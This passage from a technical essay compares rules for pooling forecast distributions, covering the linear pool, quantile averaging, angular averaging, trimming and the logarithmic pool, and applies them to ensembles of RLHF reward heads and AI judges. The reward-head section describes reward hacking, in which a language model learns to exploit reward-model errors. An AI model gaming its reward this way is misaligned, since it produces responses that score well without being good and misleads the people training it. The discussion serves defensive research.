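Part of the dispute was about forecasts of sea-level rise. De Vries and van de Wal averaged the quantiles of experts' judgments in 2015, and Bamber, Aspinall and Cooke warned the next year that this can make the result too narrow. Cooke's later table includes two ice-sheet panels, from 2012 and 2018, where the evidence was less one-sided than across all the panels. The test rejected neither rule at the 5% level in either panel. In the 2012 panel, the p-values were 0.49 for the linear pool and 0.08 for quantile averaging. In the 2018 panel, they were 0.13 and 0.09, and quantile averaging had the higher combined score.

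Advocates of quantile averaging reply that a pooled distribution's width is not all that matters. Lichtendahl and colleagues, who stress the shape of the averaged distribution, call their rule a viable alternative that is more useful under some conditions, which is a weaker claim than saying it should replace the linear pool. Results such as those for US inflation support the weaker claim, but they don't show that the distribution's shape compensates for the severe overconfidence found in many expert panels.

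Cooke argues that experts and panels vary so much that a few selected studies can support almost any conclusion, so comparisons should use a large collection of studies whose origin is known. On that evidence, quantile averaging makes forecasts more informative but less well calibrated. Cooke also rejects convenience as a reason to use it.

This is a good argument about expert panels, but it is weaker for forecasting systems with long records, which can be used to measure the systems' overconfidence. Their models may also be better calibrated than people answering unfamiliar questions. Taylor and Meng therefore treat the choice as an empirical question for each application. In their data, the rule that did better on the national Covid total did worse for most groups of states, so even a closely related record can lead to the wrong choice.

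A researcher could narrow the disagreement with a comparison that is still missing, the CRPS of both pools on the 580 expert questions with known answers. The data are public, but the questions use different units, so the researcher would first have to put the scores on a common scale. If the linear pool still did better, the experts' overconfidence would be the main reason their results disagree with the economic surveys. If the gap disappeared, much of the disagreement would come from differences in how each side measures success.

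## Rules between the two, and how to choose one from past outcomes

Several rules lie between the linear pool and quantile averaging, or use past outcomes to correct one of them. Some adjust the width of the pooled distribution, some limit the influence of outlying sources, and some give more weight to sources with better records. Most require fitting at least one number to past outcomes, and a rule fitted to a short record can do worse than a simple one.

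### In what sense each rule is an average

The mean of several numbers is the value with the smallest total squared distance from them. Both basic rules extend this idea to distributions. The linear pool is the CDF $F$ that minimizes

$$\sum_i w_i \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \big(F(x) - F_i(x)\big)^2 dx,$$

and quantile averaging gives the quantile function $Q$ that minimizes

$$\sum_i w_i \int_0^1 \big(Q(p) - Q_i(p)\big)^2 dp.$$

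In each case, the best choice at any value or level is the weighted mean of the sources there. Krüger proves that the linear pool is also the closest distribution to its sources under a wider family of scores that includes the CRPS. *HiMAP* (2026) proves that the averaged quantile function is the only minimizer of the second sum. Mathematicians call the resulting distribution a Wasserstein barycenter, and *Barycentric model aggregation in the Wasserstein space of distributions* (2025) uses it to combine models with weights learned from data.

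The two distances treat outliers differently. If one source puts all its probability on 1 and another puts all of its on 5, the squared distance is 4 between their CDFs and 16 between their quantile functions. If the gap between the sources doubles, these become 8 and 64. A distant source therefore affects the quantile average much more than it affects the probability mixture.

### Averaging along a slanted line

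Taylor and Meng propose angular averaging, which combines the CDFs along a slanted line, between the vertical averaging of the linear pool and the horizontal averaging of quantiles:

1. Rescale the horizontal axis so that the range of values is as long as the probability axis.
2. Draw a line that slopes down to the right at an angle $\theta$ to the horizontal. It crosses each CDF exactly once, because a CDF never falls.
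3. Average the crossing points, both their values and their probabilities. This gives one point on the pooled CDF.
4. Slide the line sideways and repeat until the points trace the whole curve.

An angle of 0° gives quantile averaging and 90° gives the linear pool. Taylor and Meng tried every whole-degree angle and kept the one with the best score on past forecasts.

An equivalent calculation needs no graph. It adds $\lambda p$ to each source's quantile at every level $p$, where $\lambda$ is the range of values divided by $\tan\theta$, then computes the linear pool of the altered distributions and subtracts $\lambda p$ from the pool's quantiles. For the sources that are certain of 1 and of 5, the range is 4, so $\lambda$ is 4 at 45°. Adding $4p$ spreads the first source evenly from 1 to 5 and the second evenly from 5 to 9. Their linear pool is spread evenly from 1 to 9, and subtracting $4p$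 leaves an even spread from 1 to 5.

The chance of a score of 2 or less is then 25%, compared with 50% under the linear pool and zero under quantile averaging. Angular averaging has a CRPS of 0.33 if the outcome is 3, which is better than the linear pool, and 1.33 if the outcome is 1 or 5, which is better than quantile averaging.

This calculation also shows why angular averaging has the same mean as the two basic rules. Adding $\lambda p$ raises every source's mean by $\lambda/2$, the linear pool averages the means, and the subtraction takes off $\lambda/2$. Taylor and Meng prove that angular averaging always has a lower variance than the linear pool. If the sources are shifted copies of one symmetric, single-peaked distribution, the variance rises steadily with the angle, so choosing the right angle can produce any variance between those of the two basic rules.

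The angle is meaningful only relative to the rescaled axis. One outlying source can stretch the range of values, and the same angle then gives a result closer to quantile averaging.

Angular averaging gave small gains over the linear pool. For electricity prices, it improved the CRPS by 0.4% to 0.6%. With three forecasting methods, the improvement was statistically significant for 16 of the 24 hours. For Covid deaths, the gain averaged 0.8% over the 52 series. It was 4.8% for the national total, 1.0% for the states with the most deaths, 0.9% for the middle group and 0.1% for those with the fewest. In the surveys of economists, the gain was 0.6% for US growth and 1.6% for US inflation. There was no gain for euro-area growth and inflation, where the fitted angle was almost always 90°. For euro-area unemployment, there was a loss of 0.9%.

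Angular averaging performed best in the tails, but the linear pool was about as good for the middle quantiles of the Covid forecasts. Taylor and Meng conclude that, in those data, angular averaging would be preferable for 95% intervals and either rule would be reasonable for 50% intervals.

### The median and trimming

When a few sources are far from the rest, an analyst can limit their influence by taking the median of the sources' probabilities at each value, or the median of their values at each probability level. With an odd number of sources, both methods give the same distribution. This is because the median minimizes the total absolute distance from the sources, and the absolute distance between two CDFs is the area between their curves, which is the same whether measured vertically or horizontally.

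If three sources put all their probability on 1, 2 and 9 respectively, the median puts all of its probability on 2. It stays there if the third source moves to 900, while the quantile average jumps from 4 to 301. With an even number of sources, the analyst has to average the two middle curves, and so must again choose between averaging quantiles and averaging probabilities. With only two sources, the median is the same as whichever average the analyst chooses.

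The median has two drawbacks. Its mean generally differs from the average of the sources' means, and it can miss a risk that only a minority of sources predict. If one source in five has a heavy upper tail, the median's highest quantiles come from the other four. The median is also too wide when the sources are calibrated, although Hora and colleagues showed in 2013 that it is less miscalibrated than the linear pool.

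Trimming drops some of the sources and averages the rest. Exterior trimming removes the sources with the lowest and highest means, which usually narrows a linear pool. Interior trimming removes those with means in the middle, which widens it. An analyst with enough sources can therefore use trimming to correct a linear pool that is too wide or too narrow.

### Correcting the width

Other rules keep all the sources and adjust the spread of the pool. The beta-transformed linear pool, which Gneiting and Ranjan recommend, passes the pooled probability through the CDF of a beta distribution:

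$$G(x) = B_{\alpha,\beta}\Big(\sum_i w_i F_i(x)\Big).$$

If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 1, the pooled probabilities don't change. Equal values above 1 move probability from the tails to the middle, equal values below 1 do the opposite, and unequal values also shift the centre. For example, if both are 2, the formula turns a pooled probability $u$ into $3u^2 - 2u^3$, so 5% becomes 0.7%. For sources A and B from the earlier examples, the 90% interval would shrink from [−1.30, 6.56] to [−0.64, 5.22].

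The spread-adjusted linear pool instead stretches or shrinks each source around its own median by a common factor $c$ before mixing. For symmetric sources, this changes the variance from $W + D$ to $c^2W + D$. It can correct each source's stated uncertainty but doesn't change the disagreement between them. For A and B, $D$ is 4, so the standard deviation can't fall below 2 however small $c$ is.

Gneiting and Ranjan fitted both rules to 500 past cases in each of two tests, the three-source simulation and the Seattle-Tacoma temperatures. The fitted beta parameters were all close to 1.5, and $c$ was just under 0.8, so both rules narrowed the linear pool. In the simulation, the beta transformation raised the variance of the outcome ranks from 0.066 to 0.084, close to the 0.083 expected from a calibrated forecast. For the temperatures, it raised the variance from 0.057 to 0.072. The two rules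 had nearly equal logarithmic scores, and both scored better than the linear pool on new data.

Quantile averaging allows a similar correction. Schulz and Lerch add a shift $a$ and a scale factor $s$:

$$Q(p) = a + s\sum_i w_i Q_i(p).$$

The scale factor multiplies the values, so it changes the centre as well as the spread. With $s = 1.2$, the quantile average of A and B would have a standard deviation of 1.8 instead of 1.5, but its mean would also rise from 2 to 2.4. A shift of −0.4 would return the mean to 2.

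Whether fitting helped depended on the sources. In one simulation, plain quantile averaging worked best for neural networks that were already calibrated. It closed up to 12.5% of the gap between the average network and the best possible forecast, while the linear pool closed at most 2.5%. For networks whose distributions were much too wide, fitting both $s$ and $a$ worked best by a large margin. Fitting also improved the wind gust forecasts overall, but the shift made them more biased, because average gusts were somewhat weaker in the test data than in the data used for fitting.

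### Weights from past scores

If some sources have been more accurate than others, an analyst can weight each one in inverse proportion to its average past score. For the two simplest electricity methods, this would give the 28-day record a weight of 41% and the second method 59%. Taylor and Meng also raised the scores to a power chosen from past data. A power of 5 would change the weights to 13% and 87%.

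Weighting can matter more than the choice between the two rules. With these two methods, weighting improved the linear pool by 6.1%, more than twice the gap between the equal-weight rules. But the general evidence on weighting is mixed. *The Impact of Sampling Variability on Estimated Combinations of Distributional Forecasts* (2022) cites some studies in which equal weights did slightly better than optimized ones and others in which optimized weights did better. It argues that researchers have paid too little attention to errors in estimating the models, which affect the combination's accuracy more than errors in the weights do.

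Weights that vary by probability level, which Fakoor and colleagues consider, need much more data. With 5 sources and 23 levels, there are 115 weights to fit instead of 5, or 2,645 if each pooled quantile can draw on every source's quantiles at all levels.

The table uses Taylor and Meng's Covid results to compare most of these rules on one set of forecasts. It gives each rule's gain over the equal-weight linear pool, with losses as negative numbers.

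| Rule | Fitted to past outcomes | All 52 series | National total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantile averaging | Nothing | −5.0% | 5.5% |
| Angular averaging at 45° | Nothing | 0.2% | 5.8% |
| Angular averaging, fitted angle | Angle | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Median | Nothing | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Linear pool with exterior trimming | Share trimmed | 2.8% | 5.6% |
| Weighted linear pool | Weights | 2.0% | 6.8% |
| Weighted angular averaging | Weights and angle | 2.7% | 11.6% |
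| Weighted beta-transformed pool | Weights, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ | −1.4% | 14.6% |

The median, which uses no past outcomes, beat the fitted angle overall. The beta-transformed pool was the best rule for the national total but did worse than the plain linear pool on average. The first fits used only ten weekly forecast dates, far fewer than the 500 cases in Gneiting and Ranjan's tests. On the much longer electricity record, the beta-transformed pool matched weighted angular averaging.

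### The logarithmic pool and its veto

The logarithmic pool multiplies the sources' densities instead of adding them:

$$f_{\log}(x) = \frac{\prod_i f_i(x)^{w_i}}{\int \prod_i f_i(u)^{w_i}\,du}.$$

The numerator is a weighted geometric mean, and the denominator makes the total probability equal one. For categories or yes-or-no events, probabilities replace the densities and a sum replaces the integral.

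A geometric mean is zero if any of its factors is zero, so a single source can veto an outcome. Suppose one source gives an event a 50% chance and another gives it one in a million. The linear pool gives about 25%, but the logarithmic pool with equal weights gives only 0.1%. If nine sources gave 50% and one gave one in a million, the logarithmic pool would give 20%. If the tenth source gave exactly zero, the result would be zero. The logarithmic pool is undefined for sources that each put all their probability on a different value, because its normalizing denominator is zero. *Fusion of Probability Density Functions* (Koliander, El-Laham and colleagues, 2022) explains that statisticians usually define this pool only for densities that are positive everywhere.

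Like the two basic rules, the logarithmic pool minimizes a distance from its sources, in this case the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which depends on the order of the two distributions. The divergence from the pool to a source is infinite if the pool gives any probability to something the source rules out, which is why one source can veto an outcome. Krüger points out that minimizing the divergence in the other direction gives the linear pool.

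The logarithmic pool of normal distributions is also normal, and it gives more weight to the more confident source. Pooling A and B this way gives a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 1.26, whereas both basic rules give a mean of 2. As with quantile averaging, moving the two means further apart doesn't widen the result.

If all the sources receive the same new evidence, the logarithmic pool, unlike the linear pool, gives the same answer whether you update each source and then pool or pool first and update once. This is useful when the sources share their data but started from different assumptions. It is a poor reason to use the logarithmic pool with overconfident sources, which may put close to zero probability on things that happen. Koliander and colleagues also describe a family of rules that run from the logarithmic to the linear pool, much as the angle runs from quantile averaging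 to the linear pool.

### Choosing a rule from past outcomes

An analyst with a record of outcomes can choose a rule in five steps:

1. Collect past questions together with each source's distribution as it stood before anyone knew the outcome. If the sources are models trained on the same data, use their predictions for cases left out of training. Fakoor and colleagues divide the data into five parts and retrain every model five times, each time predicting the part it has not seen.
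2. Set aside the most recent outcomes for the final comparison, and use only the earlier ones for fitting.
3. Compute the linear pool and the quantile average with equal weights, then plot their rank histograms and count how many outcomes fall inside the 50% and 90% intervals.
4. Compare the CRPS of the two pools question by question. If the decision depends on rare outcomes, also compare the quantile scores at the levels that matter.
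5. If the earlier outcomes are numerous enough, fit one spread parameter, such as the angle or a scale factor. Keep it only if it improves the score on the outcomes set aside.

Both pools have the same mean, so if the ranks in the third step cluster on one side, the analyst should first correct the centre, for example with a shift or better weights. If the ranks are balanced, the choice depends on the pools' widths. Taylor and Meng recommend quantile averaging if both pools have been too wide and the linear pool if both have been too narrow. If the linear pool has been too wide and quantile averaging too narrow, an intermediate angle should do better than either.

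The fourth step must account for chance. The analyst subtracts one pool's score from the other's on every question and divides the average difference by its standard error. A result between −2 and 2 is best treated as a tie. As in the Covid and influenza comparisons, using ratios of scores keeps the largest series from dominating, and related questions provide less information than the same number of independent ones.

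### When the record is short

Coverage is hard to judge from a small sample. Suppose a pool's 90% intervals really contain only 80% of outcomes. Over 20 independent questions, there is a 21% chance that at most two outcomes fall outside the intervals, which would make the pool look calibrated or even too wide. A perfectly calibrated pool has a 13% chance of four or more misses, and four is the number expected from the overconfident pool. A histogram of 20 ranks in ten bars would average only two outcomes per bar, so it would be almost useless.

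The number of outcomes needed to choose between the rules depends on how often one beats the other. If one rule wins on 84% of outcomes, as the linear pool did for total cases in the epidemic simulation, an analyst who picks the rule with more wins will choose wrongly 3% of the time after five independent outcomes. If it wins on 54%, as quantile averaging did for the worst week, the analyst will choose wrongly about 34% of the time after 25 outcomes and 21% after 101, and will need about a thousand to bring the error below 1%. When the rules are that close, choosing the wrong one usually does little harm.

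Taylor and Meng tested a similar strategy, switching at each date to whichever basic rule had scored better in the past. This worked for the national Covid total, where it always selected quantile averaging. Over all 52 series, it was 1.0% worse than using the linear pool throughout.

Fitted parameters are uncertain too. If errors are normally distributed, a scale factor estimated from $n$ outcomes has a standard error of roughly $1/\sqrt{2n}$ of its value, or 22% for 10 outcomes, 10% for 50 and 5% for 200. Ten outcomes may be enough to show that intervals should be twice as wide, but not to distinguish a factor of 0.9 from one of 1.1. The fitted angle for US inflation also fluctuated in the early years before rising steadily.

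Without past outcomes, a user has to choose based on why the sources disagree, as Howerton and colleagues advise, or on test questions with known answers. Taylor and Meng suggest 45° for a user with no reason to prefer either basic rule, and 22.5° or 67.5° for one with a mild preference. On the Covid data, a fixed angle of 67.5° beat the fitted angle and was 1.4% better than the linear pool, while 22.5° was 1.6% worse than the pool. A user could not have known in advance which rule to favour, but 45° avoided most of the loss from quantile averaging.

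A more cautious approach is to choose the rule with the best worst-case guarantee. Song, Wang and Kong (2026) derive such a rule in *Robust Aggregation of Quantile Statistics* for a user who needs only a single number within a known range and judges it by squared error. They assume that each additional source adds no more information than it would have added to a smaller group. If $n$ sources report medians, the best rule gives a weight of $1/n$ to their average and the remaining weight to the midpoint of the range. Four medians that average 80 on a scale from 0 to 100 would therefore give 57.5.

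If two or more sources report 80% intervals instead, no rule has a better guarantee than always answering with the midpoint. One reason is that sources with different beliefs can give the same report. For a yes-or-no event, a source that gives "yes" a 60% chance and one that gives it 90% both report a median of "yes". These guarantees cover much worse situations than most users face, so they are a better reason to ask sources for full distributions than to ignore their reports.

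## Pooling reward heads

Developers train a reward model on human judgments of which of two responses is better, then train a language model to produce responses that score highly. The reward model only approximates those judgments, so the language model can learn to produce responses that score highly without being good, which is called reward hacking. One defence is to use several reward heads, since a response that exploits an error in one head may still get low scores from the others. The pooling rule determines whether the pooled reward reflects those low scores.

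### When each head gives a single number

Suppose four equally weighted heads score a response 3, 3, 3 and −1. Quantile averaging gives a reward of 2 with no uncertainty, as it would if all four heads had scored the response 2. The linear pool gives a 75% chance of 3 and a 25% chance of −1, which has the same mean but a variance of 3.

*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) discusses three common ways to turn such scores into one reward: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. If the multiple is 0.5, these give 2, −1 and 0.5 under the linear pool. Under quantile averaging they all give 2, because the pooled reward is a single value with zero variance. A developer who uses the minimum or the variance penalty is therefore implicitly relying on the linear pool.

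Heads can differ this much through chance alone. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings. The models gave widely varying scores to one short answer about who created Superman.

### One formula behind the three rules

Hahami and colleagues derive all three rules from the usual training objective. The language model, or policy, $\pi$ should earn a high reward without moving too far from the original model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

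$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

$D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, and a larger $\beta$ penalizes it more heavily. The objective takes one reward $r$ for each response, but the heads supply a distribution $p$, so we have to choose a single number, the effective reward, to use in place of $p$.

To get a cautious answer, imagine an opponent who can replace $p$ with a less favourable distribution $Q$, but who pays $\beta$ times the divergence of $Q$ from $p$ for doing so. The effective reward is the lowest total the opponent can reach:

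$$\tilde r = \min_Q \big\{ \mathbb{E}_Q[r] + \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(Q \,\|\, p) \big\}.$$

Let $Z = \mathbb{E}_p[e^{-r/\beta}]$, and let $Q^*$ be the distribution that multiplies the probability of each reward by $e^{-r/\beta}/Z$, which shifts probability towards low rewards. For any $Q$, the expression in braces equals $-\beta \log Z + \beta D_{\text{KL}}(Q \,\|\, Q^*)$. The second term is never negative and is zero only if $Q = Q^*$, so

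$$\tilde r = -\beta \log \mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big] = \mu - \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta} + \dots$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of $p$. If $p$ is normal, the series stops after the variance term, which gives the variance penalty. As $\beta$ grows, the effective reward approaches the mean, and as $\beta$ falls towards zero, it approaches the minimum.

The table applies the formula to the four heads.

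| $\beta$ | Linear pool, exact formula | Linear pool, variance penalty | Quantile averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 1.84 | 1.85 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 2 |
| 0.5 | −0.31 | −1.00 | 2 |
| 0.25 | −0.65 | −4.00 | 2 |

When $\beta$ is 1, the opponent raises the weight of the lowest score from 25% to 95%. If all four heads give a second response a score of 1, its effective reward is 1 under either pool, so it would rank above the first response under the linear pool and below it under quantile averaging.

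When $\beta$ is 0.25, the variance penalty gives a reward of −4, although no head scored the response below −1. Hahami and colleagues acknowledge that no distribution over the heads' scores could justify such a reward. They still recommend the penalty as a default, because a handful of heads gives poor estimates of the later terms in the series. But with five heads, the variance estimate is also typically off by about 71% of the true value.

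The derivation also doesn't determine the strength of the penalty, because one $\beta$ limits the language model and another limits the imagined opponent. Hahami and colleagues set the two equal for simplicity. They also give a Bayesian derivation that reverses the signs and rewards uncertainty, which would give the first response 2.72 when $\beta$ is 1. The developer therefore has to decide whether to penalize the spread that the linear pool provides.

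If the heads output distributions, the linear pool's effective reward follows from the heads' own effective rewards $\tilde r_i$:

$$\tilde r_{\text{pool}} = -\beta \log \sum_i w_i\, e^{-\tilde r_i/\beta}.$$

If sources A and B from the earlier examples are two reward heads, with means of 0 and 4 and standard deviations of 1 and 2, their effective rewards are −0.25 and 3 when $\beta$ is 2. The linear pool gives 0.78, and quantile averaging, which has a mean of 2 and a variance of 2.25, gives 1.44. As with the lower-tail mean, the linear pool never gives a higher value than quantile averaging.

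### Whether penalizing disagreement helps

One of Banerjee and colleagues' experiments in effect compares the two pools for single-number heads. They trained GPT-2, a small language model, on the scores of ten reward models. One version used only the mean score, which is all that quantile averaging would keep. The other also used the variance, and penalized moving away from the original model more heavily on responses where the scores varied more.

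The researchers trained 80 policies using only the mean and 80 using the variance as well, then scored them with a larger reward model. Of the policies trained on the mean alone, 29% ended up worse than the original model, compared with 5% of those that also used the variance. The average score was 0.31 with the mean alone and 0.34 with the variance added, a difference that could be due to chance.

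This is limited evidence for keeping the spread, because GPT-2 is a weak model by current standards and the test used another reward model in place of human judgment. The two versions also penalized moving away from the original model by different amounts, so some of the benefit may come from more cautious training overall. Hahami and colleagues cite work by Eisenstein and others in which taking the minimum of the reward models' scores did worse than taking the mean when the models were too few or too similar.

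### Arbitrary offsets and scales

The spread across heads can be an artefact of training. Most reward models learn from pairs of responses under the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that people prefer response $y$ to response $y'$ is

$$P(y \succ y') = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(y) - r(y'))}}.$$

Each prediction depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Adding 5 to all of a head's scores leaves every prediction unchanged, so this training does not determine the head's zero point. The offset can even vary between prompts, because each comparison involves two responses to the same prompt.

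Suppose head 1 scores two responses 1 and 0, while head 2 scores them 5 and 8. The minimum scores for the two responses are 1 and 0, which favours the first. Both come from head 1, whose scores are lower only because of its offset. Centring each head's scores on zero gives 0.5 and −0.5 for head 1 and −1.5 and 1.5 for head 2. The minimum scores are now −1.5 and −0.5, which favours the second response.

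Quantile averaging is safer for pooling reward heads. If a head adds a constant offset to its rewards for a prompt, the average shifts by the same amount for every response to that prompt, so their ranking doesn't change. In the linear pool, which mixes the heads' probabilities, differences between the heads' offsets look like disagreement about the response.

The remedy in *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for measuring reward uncertainty, is a training penalty on the squared sum of each pair's two rewards, which pushes the two rewards towards equal and opposite values. The paper calls this a crucial step that practitioners often overlook.

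Differences in scale affect both pools. If one head's scores run from −10 to 10 and another's from −1 to 1, the first largely determines the average. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a score difference of 1 implies a 73% chance that people prefer the higher-scoring response, and a difference of 3 implies 95%. A head with a large scale may therefore be overconfident, which a developer can check against human comparisons left out of training. Heads trained in other ways, such as to predict ratings from 1 to 5, need their scores converted to a common scale before pooling.

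*Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators* (2026) uses a related method in reinforcement learning, with heads that predict distributions of future reward. It fits an offset and a scale factor to match each head to a reference head, then measures the variance across heads. The adjustment keeps arbitrary differences out of the variance, but it may also remove real disagreement, for example if one head correctly predicts lower rewards throughout.

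### Comparing two responses

Training and selection usually depend on which of two responses is better, so it is a mistake to pool the rewards for each response separately and then compare the results. Suppose three heads score one response 1, 2 and 3 and another 0, 1 and 2. Every head scores the first response exactly 1 higher, which implies a 73% preference for it.

Pooling each response separately hides this agreement. The mean rewards are 2 and 1, each with a standard deviation of 1 across heads, so intervals of one standard deviation run from 1 to 3 and from 0 to 2. *RewardUQ* bounds the preference by comparing the top of each such interval with the bottom of the other. Here that gives a range from 27% to 95%, and the overlap would count as uncertainty about which response is better. Centring the rewards removes the problem in this example, but heads can still make related errors on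 both responses. It is safer to subtract the two rewards within each head and pool the differences.

There may still be a choice between pools. Suppose two heads give differences of 4 and −1, which imply preferences of 98% and 27%. Averaging the differences gives 1.5, or an 82% preference. Averaging the probabilities, as the linear pool does, gives 63%. Averaging the differences is quantile averaging, but it is also the logarithmic pool of the two probabilities, because a Bradley-Terry difference is the log odds. It therefore gives extra influence to the more confident head.

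If a head outputs a separate distribution for each response, those distributions aren't enough to work out the distribution of the difference in reward. Suppose a head gives two responses normal distributions with means of 1 and 0, both with a standard deviation of 1. If its errors on the two responses are independent, the first response has a 76% chance of being better. That chance rises to 100% if the errors are always equal and falls to 69% if they are always opposite. A head trained to predict the difference directly would avoid this problem.

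### Heads that score different attributes

Some reward models have separate heads for qualities such as helpfulness, coherence and safety. These heads estimate different quantities, so their scores can differ without disagreeing. Suppose a response has a mean score of 8 for helpfulness and 4 for safety, each with a standard deviation of 1. An equal-weight linear pool has a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 2.24, but it describes the score on a quality picked at random, which is rarely of interest.

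A developer normally wants the distribution of an average of the attributes, weighted by how much each one matters. This average has a standard deviation of 0.71 if the errors in the two scores are independent, and 1 if they always rise and fall together. Quantile averaging always gives 1, so it is correct only in the second case. Neither rule can take a safety requirement into account, so if a response must score at least 5 for safety, the developer should check the safety head separately.

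A model that generates scores for all the attributes together can handle the dependence between them. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) uses a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a set of scores, and trains one version on 569,000 examples covering 19 attributes. Each draw contains a score for every attribute. Averaging the scores within each of many draws gives a distribution for the average, so neither pooling rule is needed. However, each training example has labels for only some of the attributes, so the model has little evidence about how attributes vary together if they are seldom labelled in the same example.

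### Averaging the quantiles of several heads

*DVPO* (Zhu, Xi and colleagues, 2025) is the clearest recent example of quantile averaging for heads that estimate the same quantity and output full distributions. This training method uses three heads that share one network. They predict value, the total reward still to come at each point in a response, rather than the reward for the finished response. Each head outputs 200 quantiles, and the method averages them across heads at each quantile level.

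Training then narrows the lower tail of the averaged distribution, to limit the effect of wrongly low rewards, and keeps the upper tail wide, to encourage exploration. Another loss term penalizes differences between the heads' quantiles. DVPO therefore treats disagreement between heads as noise to remove, which fits its choice to average quantiles.

Zhu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on noisy rewards and compared DVPO with other methods. These included PPO, a standard method that predicts value as a single number, and a version of PPO that has several value heads and uses the lowest of their predictions. The table shows average accuracy over seven mathematics and science tests.

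| Training data | No further training | PPO | Lowest of several heads | DVPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 34.6% | 34.7% | 36.0% | 39.7% |
| Science | 34.6% | 37.3% | 36.2% | 39.6% |

More than half of DVPO's advantage over PPO after mathematics training came from one test, the 2024 AIME, which has only 30 problems. In a separate dialogue experiment, DVPO scored 86.8%, PPO scored 85.2%, and the model without this training scored 86.3%.

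These results don't show that quantile averaging is better than the linear pool. Zhu and colleagues did not include the linear pool in their main comparisons, and DVPO differs from PPO in many other ways. The pooling rule also affects the language model only indirectly in this design, because the model learns from the mean of the distribution, which would be the same under the linear pool. The linear pool could change only how the value heads learn, by changing the shape of their training targets.

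Truncated quantile critics, an older method introduced in 2020 for robot control and similar tasks, instead combines the quantiles of several value networks into one mixture and drops the highest ones to avoid overestimating value. There seems to be no published comparison of the two rules with everything else held equal, either for reward heads or for value heads of this kind.

### Networks that differ only in their random start

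The closest evidence comes from Schulz and Lerch's forecasting networks, which resemble several reward heads trained on the same comparisons. Quantile averaging did much better than the linear pool in the simulation described earlier, where both the predicted and the true distributions were normal.

In a second simulation, the true distributions were skewed, so networks that predicted normal distributions were miscalibrated because their predictions had the wrong shape. For these networks the result reversed, and the linear pool did better. The two rules performed about equally for networks that predicted flexible quantile functions, and quantile averaging did better for networks that predicted histograms.

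Quantile averaging also beat the linear pool on real wind-gust data from Germany. Schulz and Lerch trained 100 networks of each type and repeatedly pooled random subsets of 2 to 40. For the first two types, the linear pool improved CRPS by up to 1.6% over the average network, and quantile averaging improved it by more. In their original wind-gust study, *Machine learning methods for postprocessing ensemble forecasts of wind gusts* (2021), they had already chosen quantile averaging over averaging histogram probabilities to avoid underconfidence.

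An expanded version of the comparison, which Schulz and Lerch published with Lutz Köhler in 2026, is less favourable to quantile averaging. It covers twelve datasets and seven ways of producing a group of networks. With no fitted corrections, the two rules won about equally often for networks that predicted normal distributions or quantile functions. Quantile averaging won about three quarters of the time for networks that predicted histograms.

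The best rule depended mainly on calibration. The linear pool did better when the separate networks were overconfident, and quantile averaging did better when they were calibrated or underconfident. For example, networks trained on different resamples of a dataset of only 506 Boston house prices were strongly overconfident when they predicted normal distributions or quantile functions. The linear pool corrected this overconfidence, but quantile averaging reduced it only slightly.

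Quantile averaging sometimes beat the linear pool even when the predictions were overconfident. One test used a dataset of 8,192 simulated robot-arm movements and several networks drawn from one Bayesian neural network, which learns a distribution for its weights. Two of the three types were overconfident. Quantile averaging made their predictions calibrated, apparently because averaging cancelled enough of the error, while the linear pool made them too wide. Quantile averaging generally did better when all the predictions came from one trained network in this way, and it beat the linear pool more often on larger datasets.

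Pooling two networks achieved almost half of the possible improvement, and pooling eight achieved about 90%. Schulz and Lerch recommend pooling about ten. They argue for quantile averaging only for networks that share a design and data, and suggest that a mixture may suit networks that differ in either.

These findings favour quantile averaging for reward heads that differ only in their random initialization and score responses similar to their training data. The support is weaker once a language model has trained against the heads for a while, because it will then produce responses unlike the training data, on which the heads are more likely to be overconfident. In the forecasting tests, nobody was choosing inputs to get high predictions. This difference is a reason to prefer the linear pool for training, although no experiment has confirmed it.

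### Heads that share a network

Most reward heads are small additions to one large network, so they inherit its errors. If the network represents a long answer and a thorough answer in nearly the same way, every head may overrate long answers. Neither averaging quantiles nor mixing probabilities can reveal a bias that all the heads share.

*RewardUQ* found that heads on a fixed, shared network did much better when that network had already been trained as a reward model. On a general-purpose network, they did worse than methods that adjusted the network, including one that trained a separate set of small adjustments for each ensemble member. No method was best for every model size and dataset.

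Developers can make the heads more varied, but they then partly choose the amount of variety themselves. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) adds the output of a random network to each head. If this output has too little weight, the heads are too similar, and if it has too much, it obscures what they have learned. The weight therefore affects the spread of the linear pool, although it doesn't measure how wrong the heads are. Increasing the number of heads from 10 to 100 raised average accuracy on four tests only from 56.1% to 56.6% when the reward model chose the best of 16 answers.

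A developer therefore needs to check the spread against human comparisons that the heads have not seen. The developer can multiply the spread by a factor chosen so that the pooled preference probabilities match how often people prefer each response. RewardUQ's calibration measure for bounds checks only whether the observed frequencies fall within the stated bounds. This is not enough, because very wide bounds would always pass, which is one reason the paper also uses a score that rewards confident, correct predictions.

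Comparisons collected before training can become outdated as the language model changes. To find errors in the reward heads that the model has learned to exploit, the developer needs people to compare some of the model's latest responses, especially those that all the heads score highly.

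## Pooling the scores of several AI judges

Unlike most reward heads, AI judges supply a probability for every grade they can give. A developer with several judges therefore has several distributions to pool, although these may poorly predict the grades people would give.

### Reading a judge's distribution

Language models write in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Before writing each one, the model calculates a number called a logit for every token that could come next. Lyu, Do and Pergola (2026), in *Human-Residual Steering*, take the logits $z_k$ of the allowed grades at the point where the grade is due and convert them to probabilities:

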